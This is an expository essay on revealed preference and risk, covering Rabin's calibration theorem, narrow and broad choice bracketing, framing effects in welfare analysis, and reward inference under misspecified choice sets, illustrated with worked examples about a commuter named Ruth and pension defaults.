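Even one sensible-looking refusal of a bet can mislead an observer who extrapolates from it. Suppose a woman maximises expected utility, her utility depends on her total wealth, and extra dollars never become more valuable to her as she gets richer. Suppose also that, at any level of wealth, she would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. A theorem that Rabin (2000) proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* implies that she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

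To see why, divide her wealth into blocks of $110. She refuses the bet where two blocks meet, so the upper block is worth no more to her than the top $100 of the lower one. Those are the least valuable dollars in the lower block, so they are worth at most 100/110, or 10/11, of that block's value. Each block is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as the block below it.

Now give the $110 just below her present wealth a value of 1. Everything she could ever win is worth at most

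10/11 + (10/11)² + (10/11)³ + … = 10

Losing $1,000 costs her nine full blocks and another $10. The nine blocks alone are worth at least

1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁸ ≈ 13.6

She has an even chance of losing at least 13.6 or gaining at most 10, so no prize is large enough.

Many people would refuse the small bet, but hardly anyone would refuse to risk $1,000 for an even chance of a billion. If an observer explains the woman's refusal of the small bet by a utility function for wealth, and then uses that function to manage her pension, he will keep her out of almost every investment. If he infers the function from her large decisions instead, he will predict that she hardly minds risk when $100 is at stake. In a companion essay, *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, Rabin (2000) accepts that the standard theory usefully explains why people insure against large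 losses, but not how they treat modest ones.

Paul Samuelson had come close to this conclusion in 1963. He described a colleague who turned down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200, but offered to take a hundred such bets. Samuelson proved that accepting the hundred was inconsistent for anyone who would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he might reach. After 99 bets, such a person would refuse the last one, so he should prefer 99 bets to 100, 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

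The mistake is in the utility function, not in the colleague's wanting the hundred bets, as Samuelson thought. It is hard to believe that he was wrong to want them, since they gain $5,000 on average and have about one chance in 2,300 of losing anything. Rabin remarks that a good lawyer "could have you declared legally insane" for turning them down. If the colleague would refuse the single bet whatever his wealth, each $100 of his wealth must be worth at least as much to him as the next $200 above it. The value of each $100 then grows, as his wealth falls in steps of $100, at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers, in which each term is the sum of the two before. If he were $10,000 poorer, a dollar would be worth some 800 billion billion times as much to him as it is now.

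### Changes in wealth and long runs of bets

Rabin's theorem assumes that the woman refuses the small bet over a wide range of wealth. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2005) objects that this is a fairly strong assumption about preferences, although the theorem has a reputation for assuming almost nothing because it does not require any particular utility function. An observer who has seen her refuse once does not know that she would refuse at other levels of wealth, and she might well accept if she had another $50,000.

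But the refusal does not have to hold at every level of wealth. Rabin considers someone who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever her lifetime wealth is below $350,000. Even if an extra dollar lost no more of its value to her above that level, with $340,000 she would have to turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

The economists James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj make a different objection. Expected utility theory specifies how to combine probabilities and utilities, but it does not require utility to depend on total wealth. Utility could depend on gains and losses from the person's current wealth. In that case, the woman's refusals at different levels of wealth all reflect the same dislike of risking $100 for the chance of $110, and combining them does not support conclusions about bets involving $1,000.

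Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, largely agree. They blame the assumption about final wealth and credit Cox and Sadiraj, among others, with drawing attention to it. Suppose Samuelson's colleague counts a lost dollar 2.25 times as heavily as a dollar gained, a figure Tversky and Kahneman later estimated. The single bet is then worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 225 = −12.5 to him, so he refuses it. He accepts the hundred bets because together they will almost certainly leave him with a gain.

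This makes sense of the colleague's choices only if he adds up the hundred bets before he evaluates them. If he considers each one alone, he refuses all of them. A theory based on gains and losses therefore has to specify whether a person counts them by the bet, by the day or by the year. Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that the evidence about how people value changes in wealth comes essentially from changes considered in isolation.

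Thoma's *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* raises a similar difficulty for risk-weighted expected utility. She argues that if rational people are guided by their attitudes to long courses of action, the theory recommends nearly the same choices as expected utility. Take someone who values money in proportion to its amount and has the cautious risk function r(p) = p². To this person, a single bet with an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200 is worth −100 + ¼ × 300 = −$25. A hundred such bets, taken as one gamble, are worth about $4,150, or $41.50 each, not far below the average gain of $50. Refusing one bet would therefore be poor evidence of how this person wants to handle a lifetime of similar risks.

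People treat one more bet differently from a longer series. Hadar, Danziger and Morwitz (2021), in *Choice bracketing and experience-based choice*, describe a study by Redelmeier and Tversky that used an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $500. Most people preferred playing six times to playing five. But most refused a sixth play when told that they had already played five times and did not yet know the results, even though the final odds are the same in both versions.

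Investors' apparent tolerance for risk can change in the same way. In an experiment by Thaler and colleagues, also described by Hadar and colleagues, participants divided a portfolio between a bond fund and a stock fund over 200 simulated months. They made a new choice every month, every eight months or every 40 months, and those whose choices lasted longer put more into stocks. An adviser who estimated people's risk tolerance from their monthly choices would put less into stocks than the same people would if they chose once every few years.

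### Shopping for apples and oranges

Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the problem with options A to D in a London laboratory and in a survey of the American public. They also showed some participants the totals.

| | Chose A and D, decisions shown separately | Chose A and D, totals shown |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, small real stakes | 28% | 0% |
| Laboratory, small hypothetical stakes | 34% | – |
| Laboratory, large hypothetical stakes | 54% | – |
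| Survey, large hypothetical stakes | 66% | 6% |

The drop in the right-hand column is good evidence that people had not combined the decisions. But not every bad pair of choices has this cause. In another problem, 29% of people still picked the worse pair when they were shown the totals, and Rabin and Weizsäcker admit that they have no good explanation.

They estimated that about 89% of people in the survey bracketed narrowly, assuming that everyone had the same preferences and bracketed either fully narrowly or fully broadly. Without such assumptions, the design can identify narrow bracketing only in people who chose A and D. Someone who chose A and C, for example, might have bracketed either way. The design also cannot rule out narrow bracketing for anyone, because every possible pair of answers fits some ranking of the separate options.

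Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, designed three experiments that could rule out either kind of bracketing. Participants divided money between two investments, divided money between two strangers, or bought imaginary apples and oranges. In the shopping experiment they earned

payment = $0.40 × (√apples + √oranges)²

which rewards having plenty of both fruits. Some decisions had two parts, such as two shops with different prices, and only the total purchase counted. In one of these decisions, the first shop sold ten pieces of fruit at the same price for either kind. The second gave the participant 24 tokens and charged 3 for an apple and 2 for an orange.

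| | First shop | Second shop | Total | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow bracketing | 5 apples, 5 oranges | 4 apples, 6 oranges | 9 apples, 11 oranges | $15.96 |
| Broad bracketing | 10 apples | 12 oranges | 10 apples, 12 oranges | $17.56 |

Each mixed basket is the best available in its shop. A broad bracketer sees that oranges are relatively cheap in the second shop, buys them only there, and ends up with more of both fruits.

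The tests extend the idea of revealed preference to groups of choices. Ellis and Freeman test for narrow bracketing by treating each part of a decision as a separate choice and checking whether one ranking could have produced all of these choices. Because the same part appeared in several decisions, a narrow bracketer had to choose the same thing each time, regardless of the other parts. They test for broad bracketing by treating the total from each decision as a single choice from all the totals the person could have reached. A broad bracketer's totals must all fit one ranking, and none can be a total that contains less of both goods than another available total.

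Allowing for small slips, 40–43% of participants passed the test for narrow bracketing and 0–16% passed the test for broad bracketing, depending on the experiment. Around half passed neither. Ellis and Freeman then matched each person to the model that best fit their choices, adjusting for how many different sets of answers each model allows. In the investment experiment, participants could answer in more than 63 million ways. If preferences treat the two investments alike, exact narrow bracketing allows six of these and exact broad bracketing allows 12. A compromise model, in which people give some weight to the other part, allows 35,797. After this adjustment, narrow bracketing best described 74% of people, broad bracketing 13%, and intermediate models 6%. The 74% therefore includes many people whose choices fit narrow bracketing only roughly, though better than they fit the other models.

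Difficulty with the arithmetic does not explain the results well. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, 91% of purchases earned the highest possible payment when the shopping decision had only one part. Getting people to look at both parts is also not enough to make them bracket broadly. In an online version of the investment experiment, Ellis and Freeman told some participants to examine both parts before choosing. This instruction led more people to look, but only two of the 200 people in the whole experiment counted as broad bracketers. Of 28 people known to have seen both parts of the two-part decisions before they finished choosing, 21 still bracketed narrowly.

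A prompt may have more effect when it comes with a financial incentive. Hadar and colleagues had students choose between two coffee shops every day for 30 days, learning the prices as they went. After 20 days, some students received ten coupons, each valid for one day at either shop. Others received a single coupon that covered their next ten purchases at one shop, which they had to choose in advance. In this and three other studies, people prompted to consider their choices together were more likely to choose the option that was better on average. But the single coupon also made it expensive to switch shops, so that study alone cannot show that students would have grouped their purchases without it.

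### Seeing only part of a decision

Broad bracketers can be harder for an observer to understand than narrow ones. In one part of a decision in the experiment with two strangers, participants divided $16 between the strangers. Ellis and Freeman found that narrow bracketers divided the money almost evenly, at $7.75 to $8.25, while the broad bracketers all gave $14 to one stranger and $2 to the other. In the other part, the broad bracketers gave nothing to the first stranger and $12 to the second, so both ended up with exactly $14. The average split of the $16 was $6.80 to $9.20, which on its own suggests that people did not care much about equality.

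An observer who saw only the $16 would wrongly conclude that the most careful egalitarians were indifferent to equality. An observer who assumed that everyone bracketed broadly would add up the narrow bracketers' two nearly even splits, find that one stranger had received somewhat more than the other, and wrongly infer that the narrow bracketers had accepted some inequality in return for a larger total.

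The same problem arises with choices between money now and money later, which economists often use to measure impatience. Suppose Ruth can have £100 today or £103 in a year, and her savings account pays 4% interest. If she considers the offer together with her savings, she takes the £100, because it would grow to £104 in the account. She would be right to do so even if she were perfectly patient. An observer who didn't know about the account would infer that she discounts the future by more than 3% a year. Andreoni, Gravert and colleagues, in *Arbitrage or Narrow Bracketing on Using Money to Measure Intertemporal Preferences*, point out that such choices reveal people's own discount rates only if people consider each choice separately from their other finances. If people take full advantage of market interest rates, their choices reveal only those rates.

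### When the choices cannot show the bracketing

Some people would choose the same way under either kind of bracketing. The standard example is a person with *constant absolute risk aversion*, whose attitude to a given gamble does not change as she gets richer. Her utility for a change in wealth *x* has the form

u(x) = −e^(−rx)

where a higher *r* means more caution. Suppose she is choosing a gamble *x* and already has another gamble *y* that is independent of it. Her expected utility is

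EU(x + y) = −E[e^(−rx)] × E[e^(−ry)]

The last factor is the same whichever *x* she picks, so *y* cannot change her ranking. She makes the same choice whether she thinks about *y* or ignores it, so an observer cannot tell which she did.

She would also never make the trade in Tversky and Kahneman's problem. If she is willing to sell the 25% chance of $1,000 for $240, she will not pay $250 for it after a loss, because the loss does not change what the chance is worth to her. Rabin and Weizsäcker proved that if adding the same sum to every outcome of some gamble changes how much a narrow bracketer would give up to avoid its risk, some pair of independent choices will lead her to pick a dominated combination. Among narrow bracketers who maximise expected utility, only those with constant absolute risk aversion, including the risk-neutral, always avoid such combinations.

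More generally, an observer can distinguish the two kinds of bracketing only if the person would pay more for the same thing in one choice than in another. If she would, someone can sell it to her where she values it highly and buy it back where she does not. Experimenters have tried this on participants, using three reasons for the difference in price:

| Why the price differs | Narrow | Broad | Neither |
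|---|---|---|---|
| Different amounts of money | 50.3% | 14.6% | 35.1% |
| Violations of expected utility | 13.6% | 46.3% | 40.1% |
| Violations of the weak axiom | 26.3% | 38.1% | 35.6% |

The top row resembles Ellis and Freeman's results, but broad bracketing is more common in the other two rows. Narrow bracketing therefore may not be a fixed trait, and someone who ignores her savings when she gambles may still consider her other choices in some settings.

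Bracketing can affect choices in one setting even if it makes no difference in another. The argument about constant absolute risk aversion requires the gambles to be independent. Even a farmer with this kind of utility would value a bet on drought as insurance only if he considered it together with his harvest. Zheng and Zhou (2025), in *Too risky to hedge*, use hedging to study narrow bracketing because people who ignore the risks they already face would neglect chances to offset them. In Ellis and Freeman's investment experiment, one die roll settled both parts, so even people with constant absolute risk aversion would have chosen differently depending on whether they considered the parts separately or together. Only people who valued money strictly in proportion to its amount would have made the same choices either way.

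### When narrow bracketing does no harm

Narrow bracketing does no harm when the choices do not affect one another. If Ruth's enjoyment of her lunch does not depend on which library book she borrows, the best lunch and the best book also make the best combination. Ellis and Freeman note that economic models always leave out some of the choices people face, and that this is harmless if the omitted choices neither complement nor substitute for the ones in the model. The apples in the first shop were a perfect substitute for those in the second, so ignoring them made the overall result much worse.

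Considering choices one at a time can also save effort. Ten decisions with three options each have 59,049 combinations, and most of them may differ too little to be worth comparing. Someone who is nearly neutral about small risks can judge each $100 bet by its average result and lose very little by ignoring the others.

A person may even separate her choices on purpose. Someone who knows she overspends might allow herself £30 a month for taxis and refuse to top it up from the grocery money. The limit keeps her spending down, and she would lose it if she combined the two budgets. On any one evening, though, the restriction looks irrational, because a pound saved on groceries could pay for a taxi just as well. Ellis and Freeman cite work by Simone Galperti that derives such budgets as a sensible response to one's own impatience.

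Emotions may also justify considering choices one at a time. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argue that people may care about news of gains and losses in itself, apart from what the money will eventually buy. If Ruth learns the results of two bets a month apart, each result brings its own pleasure or disappointment, so she may reasonably consider the bets separately. Rabin and Weizsäcker deny that this excuses the people who chose A and D, because those people would learn both results at once.

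## Which choices count when frames disagree

Ruth pays £3 when she thinks about one morning's fare, but she might refuse to pay £660 when she thinks about the whole year. To learn which choice reflects her preference, an observer would want to compare both with a ranking of her options that accounts for everything she cares about. Philosophers, statisticians and economists disagree about whether anyone has such a ranking. If Ruth has none, the observer must either work with the conflicting choices or find a reason to set some of them aside.

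### A standard nobody can write down

Savage's grand world could be the standard for every smaller decision. The best argument for this view is that people accept corrections from wider frames. Hardly anyone takes the $240 and gambles on the loss after seeing the totals, which suggests that people who made those choices before seeing them failed to get what they were aiming for. The grand world can be the standard even though it is too large for anyone to describe or work out. Similarly, the rules of chess settle which moves are best in any position, although no player can calculate those moves from the opening and a grandmaster can still be wrong about them.

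But chess, unlike life, has rules that define winning. Kim (2012), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, argues that people cannot have a rational standard covering everything they could care about. Kim denies that anyone has a coherent idea of an ideal world, so people cannot rank outcomes by how close each comes to one. If that is right, Ruth cannot work out how an hour with her sister compares with stronger knees at seventy, because there is no answer.

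Kim's argument seems plausible for complete rankings, but it doesn't affect the correction about the totals. Anyone who prefers more money to less can see that an extra $10 in every case is better, so a wider frame can correct a narrower one even if it isn't the widest.

### Preferences made for the occasion

Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, holds that people construct their preferences, and the small worlds in which they state them, as they decide. On this view, calculating expected utility is an argument by analogy that compares the person's decision with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. When Ruth gives rain a probability of 0.4, she treats Tuesday morning like a draw from a bag in which 40 of the 100 balls are marked "rain". The comparison works well for weather, since forecasts come with odds, but it would work poorly for deciding whether to have children, because she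 can't state the odds or the prizes with any confidence. Shafer thinks other arguments are stronger in some cases.

Shafer also rejects a common defence of Savage, that evidence that people break the postulates has no bearing on whether they ought to obey them. He replies that Savage's argument for the postulates relies on assumptions that the evidence has refuted.

On Kim's account, Ruth can make a new ranking for every decision and still have attitudes that carry over, which a frame can misrepresent. He separates a person's stable background attitudes from the beliefs and desires she deliberates with, which she constructs for each decision according to her goal. Ruth dislikes being soaked as much on Thursday as on Tuesday. If her goal on Tuesday is to arrive presentable, that dislike counts for a lot and her wish to be fitter counts for almost nothing. In January, when she is deciding how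 to get fit, the weights are reversed.

An observer might learn her background attitudes from many such choices, but he would have to know her goal each time. He should not expect her preference for the bus over the bicycle on Tuesday to hold in January.

### Consistency in large worlds

Binmore compares Savage's postulates to Euclid's geometry. The angles of a triangle drawn in a field add up to 180 degrees, but a triangle drawn from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around it, and back to the pole has three right angles. In Binmore's view, people who apply Savage's postulates to every decision make the same mistake as someone who applies Euclid's geometry to the second triangle.

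He asks why anyone should be consistent. Physicists use both quantum theory and relativity, which contradict each other where they overlap, because each predicts accurately in its own domain. He answers, crediting Savage, that consistency is worth having as the result of a process. A person asks what she would believe after each possible course of events, then revises her gut feelings where they clash until they fit together. Savage did something similar when Maurice Allais caught him giving inconsistent answers about the gambles. Once she finishes, all her later beliefs follow from one set of initial probabilities, which merely saves her from remembering the rest.

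In a large world, Ruth can't list everything that might happen, so a surprise may give her good reason to change her mind in a way that the usual rule for updating probabilities forbids. Binmore's *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* (2016) proposes a rule for such cases. Suppose Ruth gives rain a probability of 0.4, then learns that storms can stop the buses. She had never considered storms, which come only with rain. No event she had given a probability guarantees a storm, so the storm's lower probability is 0. Rain is the narrowest event she had considered that includes every storm, so the upper probability is 0.4. The rule takes a weighted average of the two, and Binmore argues for equal weights, which give 0.2.

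This view can seem too lenient, because someone who sells a chance for $240 and buys the same chance back for $250 has lost $10, whether or not she can foresee the rest of her life. Binmore could reply that a few gambles with stated odds are about as small as a world gets. That seems right, but it means the axioms can apply to a small decision even when the life around it is too large for them. Many of the conflicts between Ruth's narrow and wide choices may involve such small decisions.

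Binmore reports that even in small worlds, expected utility theory predicts people's choices reasonably well only when experimenters screen their participants. In one study he cites, they excluded people whose answers changed when only the framing of a question changed.

### A problem for every theory

Critics of expected utility often recommend a different theory for large worlds. One of these, Conviction Narrative Theory, holds that people cope with deep uncertainty by telling stories about the future. Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, accuses its supporters of a double standard because they fault probabilistic theories for failing on large-world problems but praise their own theory for how it handles small-world ones. Someone who decides by imagining how a new job would turn out also leaves out nearly everything that might happen, so the omission is no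 reason to prefer stories to probabilities.

Greco's point is fair, but an omission can still affect some theories more than others. Leaving out the rest of a person's life changes what risk-weighted expected utility recommends in the Allais gambles, but need not change what expected utility recommends. Someone who accepts that every theory must simplify still has to choose which simplification to use, and the observer cannot make that choice when Ruth's daily and yearly choices conflict.

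He has a set of choices, and perhaps a record of the frame in which she made each one, but none of these positions gives him a complete ranking.

### Keeping a record of the frame

Salant and Rubinstein record the frame alongside the option set, and they find that an observer who pools the choices and ignores the frame sometimes loses little information. If each frame only determines which ranking the person uses, and the choices meet a further condition on combining sets, the pooled choices fit a single ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked.

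In other cases, the pooled choices contain no information about the person. Suppose Ruth gives the tram a weight of 3 and the bus a weight of 2, multiplies each weight by the number of advertisements she has seen for that option, and picks the option with the larger product. With one advertisement each, she takes the tram. With two for the bus and one for the tram, she takes the bus, by 4 to 3. Enough advertising can get her to take any option from any set, so an observer who sees only her choices can't work out the weights. An observer who also counted the advertisements could, because she switches to the bus when it has more than one and a half times as many as the tram.

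A single ranking also doesn't always fit a person's choices. Someone might take the best option when he is in a good mood and the worst when he is in a bad one. Given any two options, he sometimes takes one and sometimes the other, but given three, he never takes the middle one. No ranking fits both patterns, because if the middle option doesn't clearly lose to either of the others, the ranking would allow him to take it from all three.

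Even when a ranking does fit, it may mix up what a person wants with how she chooses. Suppose Ruth likes the tram best, then the bus, then the bicycle, but her travel app lists the bus first, the tram second and the bicycle last. She considers only the first few entries, fewer when she is in a hurry, and takes the one she likes best. She takes the bus when she looks at one entry and the tram when she looks at both, so her pooled choices put the bus and the tram above the bicycle but don't rank them against each other. Someone who preferred the bus but saw the tram first would leave the same record. An observer who knows how many entries she considered can tell the two cases apart, but only if he also knows that she uses the app this way, which her choices alone would not establish.

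### Ranking only what never reverses

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a rule for an observer who can't explain why a person's choices conflict. The observer should rank *x* above *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when both are available, in which case *x* is "unambiguously chosen" over *y*.

Suppose Ruth lives five miles from work and the app can open with any of three features. With each of them she chooses according to one ranking:

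| Feature shown first | Ruth's ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Journey time | tram, bicycle, bus, walking |
| Price | bicycle, tram, bus, walking |
| Comfort | tram, bus, bicycle, walking |

The tram always beats the bus, and everything beats walking. The bicycle beats the tram in one frame and loses to it in two, and it beats the bus in two frames and loses to it in one, so the rule doesn't rank the bicycle against either. The employer learns not to buy Ruth a bus ticket if it could buy her a tram ticket. If the tram closes, the employer has no guidance on whether to give her a bus ticket or a bicycle.

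If a fourth frame is added, in which the app opens with the exercise each journey provides, her ranking becomes bicycle, walking, bus, tram. The first three frames settled four of the six possible comparisons, but adding the fourth leaves only one, that she would rather cycle than walk. The tram no longer ranks above the bus, even though she preferred it in the other three frames, and this holds however rarely the app opens with exercise. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the ranking can become "extremely coarse" when the conflicts are severe, but they prove that it approaches the ordinary ranking as the conflicts become small.

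The rule is attractive because its ranking never runs in a circle and never overrules a choice. If Ruth takes an option from a set in any frame that counts, the rule will not put another member of that set above it. No other rule with this second property ranks more pairs. An option that a person passes over can still count as best. For example, a shopper might take strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but leave with nothing when there are thirty. The rule allows us to say that nothing was the best choice from the thirty, or that the strawberry jam was, since she picks it whenever the decision is manageable.

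Bernheim and Rangel get this far because they don't treat choices as evidence of something deeper. In a later essay, Bernheim defends defining welfare directly by choice, arguing that measuring well-being and inferring it from choices both face serious conceptual difficulties. Defining welfare this way avoids the question of whether Ruth has a grand-world preference, but makes it hard to explain why her choices should guide anyone who doubts that they serve her interests.

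The rule also depends on how the observer separates frames from options. Bernheim and Rangel suggest treating a feature as part of the frame if it would change when someone else chose on the person's behalf. A red car is red whoever picks it, so colour belongs to the option. Ruth's embarrassment at refusing her neighbour's lift would disappear if her employer assigned her a bicycle, so it belongs to the frame. Salant and Rubinstein's definition would probably give the opposite answer, because a rational person can care about embarrassment. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* argues, against both approaches, that frames themselves matter for welfare. An app that opens with prices might leave Ruth worrying about money on a tram she would have taken anyway.

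### Employees whom the default does not sway

An observer usually sees each person choose in only one frame and so cannot tell whose choices would have changed in another. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to still learn something about the people whose choices would have stayed the same.

Suppose 50% of a company's employees join its pension plan when they have to opt in, and 90% are members when they have to opt out. Goldin and Reck need four assumptions:

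- *Separability*: whether an employee prefers to be in the plan does not depend on the default.
- *Exogeneity*: the employees under the two arrangements are otherwise alike.
- *Consistency*: anyone who would make the same choice under both defaults prefers what she chooses.
- *Monotonicity*: nobody would join under opt-in but leave under opt-out.

The 50% who join by filling in a form would also have stayed in if the company had enrolled them. The 10% who opt out would not have joined by themselves either. The other 40% go along with the default. The share of the consistent employees who prefer enrolment is therefore

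0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 5/6

The observer learns this without being able to say which group most individual employees belong to.

Each assumption can fail. Separability would be doubtful if employees took the default as advice. Goldin and Reck studied a large American health insurer that introduced automatic enrolment in 1998 with a contribution of 3% of salary, and they cite evidence against this reading. Employees whom the firm had not enrolled automatically did not move their own contributions towards 3%. Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, offers another reason why a preference might change with the default. People who dislike not knowing what an option will lead to can reasonably favour the status quo if it is the one option they are sure about. That seems more likely for someone who has been in a plan for years than for a new employee, who knows little about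 being in it or out of it.

The consistency assumption fails if the same bias affects people under both defaults. Some of the 10% may opt out because they give too little weight to their old age, as they also would if they had to opt in. Monotonicity fails if some employees do the opposite of whatever default the company sets, and 5/6 then becomes a minimum. As many as 10% of employees could behave this way, which would leave 40% who always enrol and nobody who always stays out. In that case, as few as 40% of all employees might prefer the plan, even though at least half enrol under either default.

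### The other 40%

A company's choice of default mostly affects the 40% of employees who go along with whichever default it sets, and the calculation does not measure their preferences. If none of them prefer enrolment, half of all employees do. If all of them prefer it, the figure is 90%. If five sixths of them prefer it, as among the other employees, the figure is 83%, but this assumes that being swayed by the default is unrelated to wanting a pension.

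The share who want the plan could easily be lower among inconsistent employees than the 5/6 among consistent ones. Suppose saving matters a great deal to those who want the plan, while those who don't want it would lose only a little by being enrolled. The first group will fill in any form to join, but many in the second won't bother to opt out. People who want the plan will then be overrepresented among the consistent employees.

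At the insurer, 49.1% enrolled under opt-in and 85.9% under opt-out. On the four assumptions, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred enrolment. Goldin and Reck had data on pay, age, sex and race, and found that groups with more consistent employees also had more who preferred enrolment. This suggests that the employees who followed the default were less keen on the plan. The estimates for everyone depend on why they followed it:

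| Assumption about those who follow the default | Share of them who prefer enrolment | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| They want the same as consistent employees | 78% | 78% |
| They want the same as consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| Within such groups, they follow the default because less is at stake for them | 56% | 69% |

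The last three rows all show a clear majority who prefer to be in the plan, which is reassuring. But the four original assumptions alone do not quite rule out that a bare majority would rather not be in it.

An experiment could narrow the range. Goldin and Reck suggest varying something, such as the length of the form, that affects how easily people follow the default but not what they want. Suppose that with a shorter form, 54% of the hypothetical company's employees join under opt-in and 84% are members under opt-out. Then 54% enrol under either default and 16% under neither. The shorter form has made another 10% of the staff consistent, and only four in ten of these want the plan. The company should then hesitate to apply the five-sixths figure to the 30% who still follow the default.

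Some of the 40% may also have no preference to discover. If people construct their preferences when they need them, these people may have had no view on pensions until the form arrived, and may not have formed one then. Goldin and Reck note that someone who thinks inconsistent choosers have no preferences worth counting can rely on the five sixths alone. The company needs more than that figure because it still has to choose a default for the inconsistent choosers.

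### Whether the broader frame should win

Ruth's employer might avoid such calculations by asking her to choose for the whole year and ignoring what she does each morning, but Bernheim and Rangel deny that the broader choice automatically has authority. They also consider choices between choices, which some people hope will settle these conflicts. On Sunday Ruth plans to cycle on Tuesday, and on Tuesday she takes the bus. Suppose her employer asks which decision should count. Her answer can affect Tuesday's journey only if she gives it before Tuesday morning, while the effort is still distant, so she will probably side with Sunday's plan. The employer could then ask whether she trusts that answer, and so on without end. A choice between choices is itself made in a particular frame, so adding it to the record can only make the ranking of the options less complete, unless somebody also discards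 the choice it rejects.

Coherence alone can't determine which choices to discard. A yearly plan fits together and a string of mornings may not, but any single choice is coherent when taken alone, so someone has to decide how much needs to fit together. Bernheim and Rangel examine one case in which coherence gives a definite answer. A person plans her spending over many periods, and the observer counts only choices in which she commits herself to all her remaining spending. The only acceptable plan is then the one she would choose at the start. This is weak support for looking ahead. Once January is over, she can no longer choose between plans that differ in what she spends in January, so no later choice can contradict her January choices between them.

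Bernheim and Rangel think a better reason to discard a choice is that the person was mistaken about her options. American visitors to Britain sometimes look left and step into traffic coming from the right, but this doesn't show that they want to be hit. Evidence of such mistakes can come from a simple test of what the person knew, or from research on attention and memory.

The people who took the $240 and the gamble on the loss probably qualify. They seem not to have noticed that they could have had $10 more in every case. The choice they would make in the wider frame should count here because that frame shows them this fact, though width alone would not be a reason to favor it.

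Ruth's fares are a harder case. On any one morning she may well have overlooked the yearly total of £660. But a question that shows her that total and describes the alternative only as "cycle instead" leaves out 220 bicycle rides, some of them in sleet. It adds up the money over the year but not the discomfort. A fairer question would show her the daily and yearly amounts of both fares and cycling. If she still chose one way by the day and another by the year, no missing fact would explain the conflict, and the employer would have no grounds for preferring the yearly answer.

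Letting an observer discard choices also risks paternalism, since he could keep discarding them until the rest matched his own opinion of what is good for the chooser. Bernheim and Rangel try to prevent this by requiring evidence about how she handled information, regardless of what she chose. Anyone who disputes a deletion can put the choice back and see whether the conclusion changes. This helps, but people ignore some relevant information in almost every decision, so someone still has to judge which omissions are serious. For extreme cases, such as dementia, Bernheim and Rangel allow the observer to substitute the choices of similar people whose judgement is intact.

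Opponents of the broader frame can also argue that the person planning ahead is the one who is mistaken. Bernheim and Rangel mention the view that people properly appreciate a reward only in the moment and intellectualise it from a distance. For example, someone planning a February ride from a warm kitchen may have forgotten what riding in the wet is like.

Even if the yearly choice reflected Ruth's interests better, that would not entitle her employer to impose it. She might prefer to decide for herself each morning, even if she decides badly. The employer could show her the annual cost and leave the decision to her, although it would still have to pick a default for employees who never reply. Before it dismisses Tuesday's bus ride as a mistake, it needs to find out what Ruth thought her options were that morning.

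## Mistakes about what the person could have chosen

An employer who doesn't know that Ruth's bicycle had a puncture on Tuesday will wrongly count her bus ride as evidence that she prefers the bus to cycling. Programs that infer what people want from their behaviour can make the same mistake, and because they use an explicit formula, we can calculate the size of the error.

### From a purchase to a probability

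*Reward inference* means estimating the goals behind someone's choices, usually as a *reward function* that gives each option a number. The learner starts from a choice it has observed and a set of options it assumes the person had. It then needs a rule for how likely someone with given goals would be to make that choice. The usual one is the *Boltzmann rule*:

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β × r_θ(c)) / Σ exp(β × r_θ(c′)), adding over every option c′ in C

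Here *c* is the choice, *C* is the assumed option set, θ is a hypothesis about the person's goals, and r_θ(c) is the reward of *c* if θ is true. β measures how reliably the person picks better options. She picks at random when β is zero and almost always picks the best option when β is large. This is Luce's rule again, with exp(β × reward) as the weight of each option.

The last step is Bayes' rule:

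P(θ | c, C) ∝ P(c | θ, C) × P(θ)

The learner multiplies its initial probability for each hypothesis by the probability of the choice under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye. She never noticed a cheaper packet with dull packaging and more peanuts. Suppose β is 1 and the learner starts with two equally likely hypotheses. Either she likes flashy packaging, and the flashy packet is worth 1 more to her than the dull one, or she likes a bargain, and the flashy packet is worth 1 less.

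If the learner assumes that she considered both packets, the probability of her purchase is e/(1 + e), or about .73, if she likes flashy packaging, and .27 if she likes a bargain. Those are also the learner's new probabilities for the two hypotheses. If it knows that she noticed only one packet, the purchase was certain either way and the probabilities stay at .50. A third assumption reverses the inference. Suppose the learner thinks she turned down an even flashier and dearer packet, with the same difference of 1:

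| Packets the learner assumes she considered | Probability that she likes flashy packaging |
|---|---|
| Only the one she bought | .50 |
| That one and a cheaper, duller one | .73 |
| That one and a dearer, flashier one | .27 |

More data can make the error worse. After five such purchases, a learner that assumes she compares the flashy packet with the dull one each time will be 99% sure that she likes flashy packaging. A learner that started with a 50% probability that she had never noticed the dull packet would be only 55% sure, because someone who had noticed it would probably have bought it at least once, so the purchases suggest that she hadn't.

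### Five kinds of error

Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by how the learner's list of options differs from the list of options the person actually had, and by whether she could have chosen the option on either list that best serves her real goals. The learner's list can be too short, too long, or partly right, with each list containing something the other lacks. They leave out cases where the person chooses something missing from the learner's list, since the learner can detect that and fall back on a safe default.

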